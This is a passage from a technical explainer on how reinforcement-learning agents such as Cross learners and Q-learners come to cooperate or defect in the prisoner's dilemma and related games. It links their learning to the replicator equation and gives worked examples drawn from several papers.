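In four rounds out of five, the learner becomes slightly more cooperative. But a successful defection moves it 15 times as far in the other direction, so on average x falls by 0.0034 a round. No payoff makes the learner less likely to repeat its action. A cooperator whose partner defects earns 0 and does not change.

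### From the learning rule to the equation

The same calculation works for any policy. Let E_C be the learner's average payoff when it cooperates and E_D its average payoff when it defects, given how its partner currently behaves.

1. With probability x, the learner cooperates. Its x then rises by δ(1 − x)E_C on average.
2. With probability 1 − x, it defects. Its x then falls by δxE_D on average.
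3. The expected change is therefore x × δ(1 − x)E_C − (1 − x) × δxE_D.
4. Both terms contain δx(1 − x), so the expected change is δx(1 − x)(E_C − E_D).

Apart from the factor δ, this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. At x = 0.9, the first section's equation gave −0.171. Dividing by 5, because the payoffs here are smaller, and multiplying by δ = 0.1 gives the −0.0034 in the example.

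Now count each round as δ units of time and let δ shrink towards zero. The learner takes more and more rounds to cover the same stretch of time, each round changes its policy less, and the jagged path approaches a smooth curve. The partner is learning too, and cooperates with probability y. The two learners then follow a pair of equations:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)/5

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 + x)/5

This is the two-player replicator equation, with each player's policy in place of a population. If the players start with the same policy, their policies stay identical, and both follow the first section's equation at a fifth of the speed. With δ = 0.001, two learners who start at x = 0.9 will cooperate half the time after about 6,400 rounds and one per cent of the time after about 26,700.

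If the players start with different policies, the one with the more cooperative partner learns to defect faster. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the second player's probability of cooperating falls 1.7 times as fast as the first player's, because defecting gains more against someone who usually cooperates.

### What the theorem guarantees

Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, a paper on pricing algorithms, states the theorem precisely. For any finite time and any margin of error, if the learner's steps are small enough, its policy at that time will very probably lie within that margin of the replicator equation's solution. This is because a learner with tiny steps plays many rounds before its policy changes much, so the luck in those rounds averages out.

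Simulations are consistent with this. Bloembergen and colleagues ran pairs of Cross learners with δ = 0.001 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, starting from several policies. The learners' paths followed the curves that the replicator equation predicts, as they also did in a coordination game and in matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses.

The theorem does not cover a learner with a fixed step size that goes on playing forever. Each round of mutual cooperation makes the next one more likely, so two lucky learners can settle into cooperation before either of them happens to defect. If both start at x = 0.9, the chance that neither ever defects depends on the step size:

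| Step size δ | Chance that neither learner ever defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 700 trillion |

The replicator equation predicts that cooperation dies out from this starting point. Under Cross's original rule, cooperation would survive in most pairs. Its survival depends on where they start and on neither player happening to defect against a cooperator, since doing so even once would give a payoff of 1 and send x straight to 0. At small step sizes, pairs become extremely unlikely to avoid defection by luck.

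### Is Cross learning a special case?

Börgers, Antonio Morales and Sarin showed in 2004 that any learning rule that improves its performance from one round to the next in every unchanging environment must be a generalised form of Cross learning. The generalised rule may first rescale payoffs and shift them up or down, and it too is closely connected to the replicator equation. Norman cites this later theorem, which partly answers the possible objection that Börgers and Sarin chose a rule that happens to fit.

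A quite different rule leads to the same equation. In a model that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, take as their starting point, each player keeps a running total of what each action has earned, or would have earned, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The logarithm of the odds of cooperating, ln(x/(1 − x)), is then the difference between the two totals. This difference changes at the rate E_C − E_D, so

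dx/dt = x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D)

With the unscaled payoffs, E_C − E_D is −(1 + y), which lies between −1 and −2, so the odds of cooperating shrink by a factor of at least 2.7 per unit of time. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that if one action is worse than another whatever the other players do, it dies out under this rule and a wide family of related ones.

Not every version of trial-and-error learning gives the replicator equation. In the working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin consider a broader class of Bush and Mosteller's models and give the conditions under which the replicator equation follows. When those conditions fail, the learning dynamics combine the replicator equation with a second effect, which they call probability matching. In psychology, the term refers to choosing each option about as often as it succeeds, instead of always choosing the better one.

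### Adding exploration

Once a Cross learner has become certain to defect, it will never cooperate again, whereas a Q-learning agent with Boltzmann choice always has some chance of trying either action.

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, and Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, extended the connection to agents of this kind. The simplest case is an agent with no states and a discount factor of 0. Suppose that it revises both of its estimates at the same pace:

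1. Each estimate moves towards the average payoff of its action. Q_C changes at the rate α(E_C − Q_C), and Q_D at the rate α(E_D − Q_D).
2. Under Boltzmann choice, ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_C − Q_D)/τ.
3. The log odds therefore change at the rate (α/τ)(E_C − E_D) − (α/τ)(Q_C − Q_D). By step 2, the last part equals α ln(x/(1 − x)).
4. Multiplying by x(1 − x) turns a change in the log odds into a change in x.

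The result is:

dx/dt = (α/τ) x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D) − α x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

The first term, called the selection term, is the replicator equation multiplied by α/τ. It moves the agent towards whichever action has the higher payoff, and it is stronger when the temperature τ is lower.

The second term comes from exploration. It is zero when x = 0.5, negative above and positive below, so it pulls the agent towards choosing at random. Tuyls and colleagues compare it to mutation.

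Sato and Crutchfield get the same two terms from agents that add up their past payoffs and gradually forget them. The exploration term comes from the forgetting, which keeps the gap between the two actions' total payoffs from growing without limit. If the agents forget nothing, the term disappears, the gap keeps growing, and the agents end up almost certain to choose the better action.

A Q-learning agent revises only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the two-term equation is therefore only an approximation for such an agent.

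### Where two Q-learning agents settle

Suppose that both agents have the same policy and τ = 1, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The payoff gap E_C − E_D is −(1 + x). Leaving out the factor α, which only sets the speed, the two terms are:

| Probability of cooperating | Selection | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.171 | −0.198 | −0.369 |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
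| 0.227 | −0.215 | +0.215 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.099 | +0.198 | +0.099 |

Above 0.227 cooperation falls, and below it cooperation rises. The agents settle where the two terms cancel, which happens when

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −(1 + x)/τ

There is no formula for x, but the solution is easy to find numerically:

| Temperature τ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.50 | 2.25 |
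| 2 | 0.34 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, prove that the prisoner's dilemma has only one such resting point at any temperature above zero, and that the agents reach it whatever policies they start with. Exploration rules out endless cycles in games with two players and two actions, but not in larger games. Sato and Crutchfield found that two learners who forget can cycle forever or behave chaotically in rock-paper-scissors.

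Economists call a resting point like this a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses actions with higher payoffs more often, but not always, given how the other player actually behaves. As the temperature falls, the equilibrium approaches mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium.

At a temperature of τ = 1, each agent accurately estimates the value of cooperation at 0.68 and of defection at 1.91, but its choices are noisy enough that it still cooperates 23 per cent of the time. An agent that always defected against such a partner would earn 1.91 a round instead of 1.63. When both agents choose more randomly, however, both earn more.

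An agent with the same temperature that meets only cooperators cooperates less, about 12 per cent of the time, because defecting earns it 2 more than cooperating rather than 1.23 more.

### The learner behind the equation

The replicator equation can therefore stand for individual learning, but the learner it describes is a very limited one:

- **It doesn't respond to what happened last round.** Its policy is a single probability of cooperating, which it uses whether its partner has just cooperated or just defected.
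- **It doesn't look ahead.** Only the payoff from the current round counts, so it cannot learn that defecting today may cost it a partner's cooperation tomorrow.
- **It doesn't explore.** It tries an action only as often as its current policy allows, and it never goes back to an action that it has dropped completely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, learning of this kind eliminates cooperation when the steps are small, just as reproduction or copying does. Adding exploration leaves some cooperation, but only to the extent that the agents fail to act on what they have learned. Learners that remember past rounds can do better. Even Cross learners can collude if, as in Norman's simulations, they choose between whole strategies for a repeated game instead of single moves.

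Treating x as one player's policy can still change the prediction in other games. In the five-player public goods game with r = 6, copiers drift towards defection, but five Cross learners taking small steps would learn to contribute.

### A population of learners

A population of learners is harder to describe than a pair. Learners can each have a different probability of cooperating, and the average of these probabilities is not enough to predict what happens next.

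Suppose that an action's payoff depends only on how many people in a large population cooperate, so that E_C − E_D is the same for everyone. Each Cross learner changes its policy at the rate x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D). Averaging over the population gives:

change in average cooperation = (E_C − E_D) × [m(1 − m) − V]

where m is the average probability of cooperating and V is the variance, a measure of how much the learners differ. If everyone has the same policy, V is 0 and this is the replicator equation. Otherwise the average moves more slowly.

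With a payoff gap of −0.5, three populations that all cooperate half the time on average behave very differently:

| Policies in the population | Variance V | Change in average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates with probability 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Half cooperate with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.045 |
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 0.25 | 0 |

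The last population consists of pure cooperators and pure defectors, the kind of population the replicator equation originally described. Under reproduction or copying, cooperation would fall at a rate of 0.125. If the same individuals are Cross learners, cooperation stays constant because none of them ever tries the other action.

To predict how such a population changes, a model has to follow the whole distribution of policies. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, derived an equation for this, which they call the replicator continuity equation. If p(x, t) is the density of learners with policy x at time t, it takes this form when there are two actions:

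∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p × x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D)]

Physicists use equations of the same type to describe the flow of a fluid. The number of learners in any narrow range of policies rises when more learners enter the range than leave it, and the replicator equation gives how fast each learner moves.

In a social dilemma, these differences between learners mostly affect the speed of the decline, since every learner that still tries both actions moves towards defection. In games with several equilibria, they can also affect the outcome. Lahkar and Seymour studied coordination games with three actions and found that the equilibrium the population reaches depends on how varied its initial policies are. In one game with two actions, the average policy settled at an equilibrium while the learners still differed from one another.

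Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, extended this approach to other kinds of learner. In a public goods game where a cooperator always earns 0.5 less than a defector, their equation's predictions matched the average behaviour well in 100 simulations of 1,000 agents each. Cross learners whose initial policies clustered around one half moved to defection. Q-learning agents settled at a probability of defecting of about 0.7, because they never stopped exploring.

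## Where does the replicator equation misdescribe a learner?

With an exploration term added, the replicator equation predicts that two Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma settle at a single rate of cooperation, 23 per cent at a temperature of τ = 1. In one simulation, however, agents running the actual algorithm cooperated almost all the time for about two million rounds, then began to swing back and forth without settling.

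The prediction depends on three assumptions:

- the agent revises its estimates for both actions at the same pace;
- the agent sees many rounds between one change of policy and the next, so that luck averages out; and
- the payoffs stay the same whatever the players have done before.

If the agent revises one estimate more often than the other, or if past play changes the payoffs, cooperation can differ greatly from what the replicator equation predicts. Small samples mostly make the path noisier, but in a game with more than one stable resting point, noise can also determine which one the agent reaches.

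### Only the chosen action gets an update

Because Q-learning revises only the estimate for the chosen action, an agent that cooperates with probability x revises Q_C in a fraction x of rounds and Q_D in the rest. On average, the estimates change at these rates:

Q_C: αx(E_C + γM − Q_C)

Q_D: α(1 − x)(E_D + γM − Q_D)

Here M is the higher of the agent's two estimates. The selection-plus-exploration equation leaves out the factors x and 1 − x. This matters little while the agent tries both actions often. But if it cooperates in one round out of 100, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0, it needs about 7,000 rounds to halve an error in Q_C, compared with 70 for Q_D.

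The same omission removes the discount factor from the equation. If the agent updates both estimates at the same rate, γM adds the same amount to each, so γ does not affect the agent's choices, which depend only on the difference between the estimates. If the rates differ, the agent adds γM more often to the estimate for the action it already prefers, so γ affects behaviour even when the game never changes.

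Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010. They kept the equation, which Tuyls had helped to derive, and changed the algorithm. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning multiplies the learning rate by κ/p, where p is the probability that the agent chooses the action and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.02 for an action with p = 0.5, and 0.5 for an action with p = 0.02. The rarer action is updated 1/25 as often, but its multiplier is 25 times as large, so both estimates move at the same average pace. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so the correction is incomplete for actions that the agent chooses with a probability below κ.

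*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) keeps the algorithm but changes the equation to apply the two rates above to each agent. The model has to track all four estimates because agents with the same policy can have very different estimates. For example, an agent with estimates of 0 and 0 and an agent with estimates of 25 and 25 both cooperate half the time, but they respond differently to the next payoff.

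The corrected model has the same rest point as the old one. Whether the agents reach it, and how quickly, depends on the discount factor and their starting estimates.

### Cooperation that looks stable

Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The old equation predicts that the agents will settle within a few hundred rounds. Two of their runs went as follows:

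| Starting probabilities of cooperating | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.48 | One agent almost always defected. After about 70,000 rounds, both began to oscillate. |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | Both cooperated almost always for about two million rounds. One then switched to defection, and later both began to oscillate. |

The timings vary from run to run because the agents choose at random. The long spell of cooperation comes about like this:

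1. Both agents start by cooperating most of the time. Each round of mutual cooperation pays 3, so Q_C climbs towards the value at which it equals 3 + 0.8 × Q_C, which is 15.
2. Defecting against this partner would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But the agent rarely defects, so Q_D stays far below that.
3. Suppose that Q_D is 3 by the time Q_C reaches 15. With a gap of 12, the agent defects about once in 160,000 rounds.
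4. Each defection raises Q_D by only 0.01 × (17 − 3) = 0.14, so the next one comes only slightly sooner.
5. After more than a million rounds, Q_D catches up and the agent defects regularly. Its partner's payoff from cooperating then collapses.

If γ were 0, Q_C would rise only to 3. Even if Q_D were still 0, the agent would defect about once in 20 rounds and soon learn that defecting gives a higher payoff.

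The spell of cooperation also depends on low starting estimates. When Goll and colleagues started the agents with estimates around 25, the most any action could be worth in this game, no long spell occurred. Every action then turns out worse than the agent expected, so the agent keeps switching and revises both estimates.

Goll and colleagues conclude that such cooperation is temporary and that a partner could exploit it. In the example, a partner who switched to defecting every time would earn 5 a round for about 800 rounds before the agent's Q_C fell from 15 to 3. For predicting behaviour, though, the temporary phase may matter more than the resting point. No two people will play two million rounds, so a model of people with these settings would in effect predict cooperation.

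### Oscillations

The other surprise is that the agents may never settle. From starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, Goll and colleagues trace the process step by step:

1. All the estimates rise from about 0. Defecting pays more, so Q_D rises faster and both agents cooperate less. The second agent is slightly ahead, and soon almost never cooperates.
2. The first agent now faces a defector. Its estimates approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates 27 per cent of the time.
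3. Against this partner, the second agent's estimates should be 9.1 and 10.4, which would make it cooperate 22 per cent of the time. It updates Q_D often and Q_C hardly ever, so it goes on defecting for tens of thousands of rounds.
4. Its rare attempts at cooperation eventually lift Q_C, and it begins to cooperate. The first agent's payoffs improve, but it mostly defects, so its Q_D rises well before its Q_C. It stops cooperating.
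5. The second agent's payoffs fall. Its Q_D drops quickly towards its Q_C, and it cooperates even more.
6. The agents have now swapped roles. The process starts again, and each turn is shorter than the long first phase.

Each agent keeps adjusting to a partner who has already changed.

With temperature τ = 1 and α = 0.01, the model's resting point is stable when the discount factor is below about 0.75, and agents spiral in towards 23 per cent cooperation. Above 0.75, any difference between the two agents' starting policies leads to a permanent cycle, so they reach the resting point only if they stay identical. The threshold depends on the temperature.

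Because these agents don't remember the last round, a higher γ changes their behaviour only by making the outdated estimate more outdated. This matters for models that use γ to represent concern for the future.

### The same problem with a different choice rule

Outdated estimates can also support cooperation under ε-greedy choice. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b. Apart from mutual defection, they found a second resting point at which the estimates for the two actions are equal. It exists when

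ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is 0.29. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 99 per cent cooperation, even though defecting always yields a higher payoff.

While both agents favour cooperation, occasional random defections earn 2 and slowly raise Q_D until it overtakes Q_C. Both agents then defect, earn almost nothing, and update Q_D in nearly every round. Q_D soon falls below Q_C again, and they return to cooperating. They spend much longer cooperating than defecting because Q_D rises slowly and falls fast.

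The calculation assumes that the two agents always hold identical estimates and so switch their preferred action at the same time. Agents reach this resting point from high starting estimates, which prevented long cooperation in the simulations by Goll and colleagues. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to too little exploration, and it disappears once ε exceeds the limit.

### Small samples between updates

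An ordinary Q-learning agent revises its estimates after every round. A batch learner plays many rounds with the same policy and averages the results for each action before revising its estimates. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) derives deterministic equations for batch learners by letting the batch grow without limit. In a game that never changes, the paper's Q-learning equation is a discrete-time version of the selection-plus-exploration equation.

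Large batches remove the update problem as well as the noise, because the agent tries every action many times before it changes anything. Small batches may not. For an agent that cooperates one per cent of the time:

| Rounds in a batch | Chance that the agent never cooperates in a batch | Rounds needed for 100 changes of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | about 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 50,000 |
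| 5,000 | close to 0 | about 500,000 |

Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, tested these three batch sizes in a two-state version of matching pennies and in a single-agent problem. The learners' paths followed the equations more closely as the batches grew. According to Goll and colleagues, Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, found good agreement for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

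An agent could save effort by storing past rounds and learning from them again. Barfuss tried this in the 2020 study and cut the number of rounds from about 505,000 to 5,100. It worked for a single agent but not for two, because the method did not account for the other player's actions. Barfuss therefore reads the equations as describing a learner with unlimited memory of everyone's actions, much as the original replicator equation describes an unlimited population, but few real learners come close to either.

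#### Noise around one resting point

*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) isolates the effect of small samples. Two players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move). They know what each strategy would have earned, so they update the strategies they did not use as well as those they did. They also gradually forget old results.

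At the settings Galla chose, solutions of the smooth equation spiral in to a fixed mixture of the three strategies, but players who observe only ten moves between updates keep cycling between cooperation and defection. Chance errors in their samples push them away from the fixed mixture, and they circle it on the way back until new errors push them away again. The size of the cycles is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of moves observed, so observing four times as many moves halves it. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports the same kind of cycle in public goods games.

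The average of 100 of Galla's simulations followed the smooth equation closely. In this case the equation predicts average cooperation among many pairs well, but it is a poor guide to what any one pair will do at a given moment.

#### Noise between two resting points

In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. The replicator equation predicts that agents who start by defecting will keep defecting. Geng and colleagues found that agents who learn from small samples can escape mutual defection.

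In their example, mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 2 and cooperating against a defector 0, with α = 0.1. If exploration is rare, their formulas give these approximate rates for a batch of B rounds:

- from defection to cooperation: exp(−0.63B)
- from cooperation to defection: exp(−40B)

The agents are far more likely to move from defection to cooperation than back, so they end up spending most of their time cooperating. But doubling the batch size from 16 to 32 makes escapes from defection about 22,000 times rarer, so whether cooperation appears within any realistic time depends on the batch size.

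In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation's only stable resting point is mutual defection, so there is no stable cooperative state for sampling noise alone to push the agents into.

### Games that change with play

In a game that never changes, both actions lead to the same future, so the discount factor γ drops out when the agent updates both estimates equally. If defecting today damages a fishery or a pasture, the two actions lead to different futures. The agent then has to compare the long-run value of each action, not only the current payoff, and γ stays in the equation.

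Barfuss and colleagues studied agents learning in two prisoner's dilemmas. When the agents played either game alone, they learned to defect. When their actions could move them between the two games, they learned to cooperate if the discount factor γ was high enough.

In another pair of games, exploiting a partner pays 10, so taking turns earns each player 5 a round, more than constant cooperation does. Agents with a low γ always defected. Agents with a higher γ learned to take turns, using the state of the game as a signal for whose turn it was, but only if their starting policies differed slightly. When both agents initially chose each action with a probability of exactly 0.5 in every state, they never came close to taking turns.

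#### When cooperating keeps the environment healthy

Geng and colleagues worked out how high γ must be in a donation game with two states. Cooperating always costs 1, and it gives the partner 5 in the productive state and 2 in the degraded state. The next round is productive if both players cooperate and degraded otherwise. Each player sees only the current state.

Suppose that both players always cooperate, and one considers defecting once:

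1. The defector saves the cost of 1 now.
2. In the next round the game is in the degraded state, so the defector earns 1 instead of 4. This loss of 3 is worth 3γ today.
3. Both players cooperate in the degraded state, so the round after that is productive again and nothing else is lost.

Cooperating is therefore better if 3γ is greater than 1, which means γ is above one third. In general, γ must exceed the cost divided by the difference between the two benefits.

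A similar condition holds for groups. In their two-state public goods game, a productive state has synergy factor r_A and a degraded state has r_B. Each defector raises the chance of degradation, and recovery needs everyone to contribute. Contributing in both states is stable for groups of size N if

N < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so groups of three or four can sustain contributions. If the game always stayed in the productive state, groups of three would learn to defect, because 2.8 is less than 3.

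These conditions determine when cooperation will last, but not whether agents will learn to cooperate. In the two-state donation game, always defecting is also stable. But in 100 simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that began with estimates favouring defection consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Those agents used batches of 64 rounds, which left enough noise for them to escape from defection, and a γ of 0.999, far above the threshold of one third.

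#### How much exploration helps

In a second paper, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a harsher environment. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. Any defection ruins the environment, and nobody earns anything until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 each round.

The agents use actor–critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of actions and another gradually adjusts the policy. An exploration parameter affects the resting points in the same way as the temperature τ.

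With γ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 40. Defecting once against a cooperator is worth only about 16, because recovery takes 20 rounds on average. But if the partner always defects, the environment collapses whatever the learner does, and cooperating only lowers the learner's payoff by 1. So both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves.

Solving the model's equations gives the following long-run rates of cooperation while the environment is healthy:

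| Exploration | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | 34% | nearly 100% from any start |
| 3 | 42% | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 45% | 51% |

When γ = 0, exploration only makes choices more random, as in a fixed game. When γ = 0.9, moderate exploration stops the agents from becoming firmly committed to defection, so they cooperate together more often and the environment stays healthy for longer. This raises the value of cooperating, so they cooperate still more. Too much exploration weakens the preference for cooperating as well, and the agents end up choosing almost at random.

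The selection-plus-exploration equation for a fixed game leaves out how today's action affects tomorrow's payoffs. The newer equations still assume that an agent's estimates keep up with its policy. When Geng and colleagues checked them against simulated agents in matching pennies, they set the learning rate for the estimates to 100,000 times the rate for the policy. Ordinary Q-learning does not separate the two rates this way, and Goll and colleagues expect outdated estimates to cause similar problems in two-state games that rarely change state.

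## How can two self-interested learners come to cooperate?

In the two-state games above, defecting damaged an environment that both players depended on, so far-sighted agents learned to preserve it. A partner who responds to what an agent did last round can have the same effect, because defecting now lowers the agent's later payoffs even though the game doesn't change.

### A state that records the last round

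An agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma is always in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own move written first. Its Q-table therefore has four rows:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Q(CC, C) | Q(CC, D) |
| The agent cooperated, its partner defected | Q(CD, C) | Q(CD, D) |
| The agent defected, its partner cooperated | Q(DC, C) | Q(DC, D) |
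| Both defected | Q(DD, C) | Q(DD, D) |

An agent with states can learn that its partner cooperates after some rounds and defects after others, which an agent without states cannot. When the agent defects after mutual cooperation, it moves to state DC, and its update to Q(CC, D) includes the discounted value of that state. If the partner retaliates, DC is worth less than CC, and Q(CC, D) falls.

An agent that chooses between two actions in each of four states has 16 possible policies. Some of these reward cooperation or punish defection, so reciprocity needs no special programming.

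The rest of this section uses the payoffs R = 1, S = −b, T = 1 + b and P = 0, with b between 0 and 1. Defecting earns a player b more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. In the examples, b = 0.2.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

A win-stay, lose-shift agent repeats its last action after earning one of the two higher payoffs (T or R) and switches after earning one of the two lower ones (P or S). It therefore cooperates after CC and DD, and defects after CD and DC.

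Suppose that two such agents are cooperating, and one of them defects once:

1. The defector earns 1.2 instead of 1.
2. In the next round, the defector repeats its successful move, and its partner switches to defection. Both earn 0 instead of 1.
3. Both have now done badly, so both switch to cooperation, and everything is as it was before.

A learner that defects once gains b now but loses 1 in the next round, a loss discounted to γ. Cooperation therefore holds when γ is at least b.

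With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, and leaving out exploration, the estimates of an agent facing a win-stay, lose-shift partner approach these values:

| Last round | Cooperating | Defecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 10.0 | 9.3 | Cooperate |
| CD | 7.9 | 9.0 | Defect |
| DC | 7.9 | 9.0 | Defect |
| DD | 10.0 | 9.3 | Cooperate |

Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes the better action in every row, so neither agent gains by changing its policy. The gap of 0.7 in the first and last rows is γ − b.

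For other payoffs, one defection gains T − R and loses R − P in the next round, so the discount factor γ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives this condition and confirms it in simulations where two Q-learners take turns learning. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1, and γ is always below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift can't sustain cooperation.

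#### The alternatives

According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022), two ε-greedy learners that rarely explore can jointly settle on only three policies: win-stay, lose-shift; always defecting; and Grim. A Grim player cooperates if both players cooperated last round and defects otherwise, like the partner in the first section's example of foresight.

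Grim punishes more harshly, so it can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor. The threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.17 in the game with b = 0.2 and 0.5 with the textbook payoffs. But at ε = 0.01, an accidental defection ends mutual cooperation between two Grim players about once in 100 rounds. They return to it only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover in two rounds.

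Grim can also break down because agents care too much about the future. While both agents are defecting, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by b, but it restores cooperation if the partner happens to explore at the same moment. A sufficiently patient agent expects to gain more from that chance than it loses. At b = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula implies that Grim is unstable when γ exceeds 0.89.

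Tit-for-tat is missing from the list because it would require the agent to cooperate after CC and defect after CD, although the same action is best in both states. A tit-for-tat partner will cooperate next if the agent has just cooperated, whatever the partner itself did, so the agent faces the same situation in CC and CD.

### What the one-shot game leaves out

In the one-shot game, the replicator equation always ends in defection. If the members of a population choose between whole strategies for a repeated game, the same equation can predict cooperation. Suppose that some play Grim and the rest always defect. With γ = 0.9, each strategy earns the following in total over a long relationship:

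| | Against Grim | Against always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 10 | −0.2 |
| Always defecting | 1.2 | 0 |

Grim earns more on average than defection, and takes over, if its share of the population is above b(1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 2.2 per cent here and 20 per cent at γ = 0.5. Below it, defection takes over.

Much of the difference between the one-shot replicator equation and a Q-learner with four states therefore comes from the repeated game, which a modeller can add to either. But a Q-learner can find Grim or win-stay, lose-shift by trial and error, whereas the replicator equation only changes the shares of strategies that the modeller has put into the population.

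The two approaches can also make similar predictions. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schäfer (2024) simulated pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners that remember one round. A quantity calculated from a replicator equation with random shocks predicted which payoffs and discount factors would lead them to cooperate.

### Learning rate and discount factor

Two agents that already play win-stay, lose-shift will continue to do so when γ is at least b. Whether they learn the strategy also depends on the learning rate.

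Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated pairs of agents across the whole range of α and γ, with b = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. They ran each combination 50 times from different starting values and measured cooperation after the first four million rounds. The results fall into three regions:

| Region | α | γ | Example | What the agents do |
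|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small | Large | α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | Both play win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate almost all the time |
| II | Large | Small | α = 0.9, γ = 0.5 | Both always defect |
| III | Small | Small | α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 | Both mostly defect, but return to mutual cooperation for short periods |

The two agents earn about the same in all three regions, except near the edges. On the border between I and II, for example at α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, one agent may keep cooperating while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. The first then averages 0.4 a round and the second 1.1. Ding and colleagues suggest that such tolerance of defection is a sign that cooperation is about to collapse.

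#### Why γ must be large

An agent whose partner has just exploited it can retaliate or tolerate. Retaliating under win-stay, lose-shift means earning 0 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). Tolerating a partner who defects every other round means earning 1, then −b, then 1 again, and so on, which is worth (1 − γb)/(1 − γ²). With b = 0.2:

| γ | Value of retaliating | Value of tolerating |
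|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.57 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

When γ is below about 0.57, an agent does better by tolerating exploitation, and its partner has no reason to stop exploiting it. This threshold is much higher than b. At γ = 0.4, two agents that already play win-stay, lose-shift have no reason to defect, but learners are unlikely to arrive at that policy together.

#### Why α must be small

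Ding and colleagues attribute cooperation to predictability. An agent can learn that defection brings retaliation only if its partner's policy stays the same for long enough, and a high learning rate makes policies change too easily.

The Q-values for γ = 0.9 give an idea of how easily. Suppose that both agents are cooperating and one defects by accident. For the other, cooperating has just brought −0.2 and a move to state CD, which together are worth 7.9 instead of the expected 10. Its estimate Q(CC, C) falls by 2.1α:

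- At α = 0.1, it falls to 9.79, still above the 9.3 for defecting. The agent will go on cooperating after mutual cooperation.
- At α = 0.5, it falls to 8.95. The agent will now defect the next time both have cooperated, although its partner's policy has not changed.

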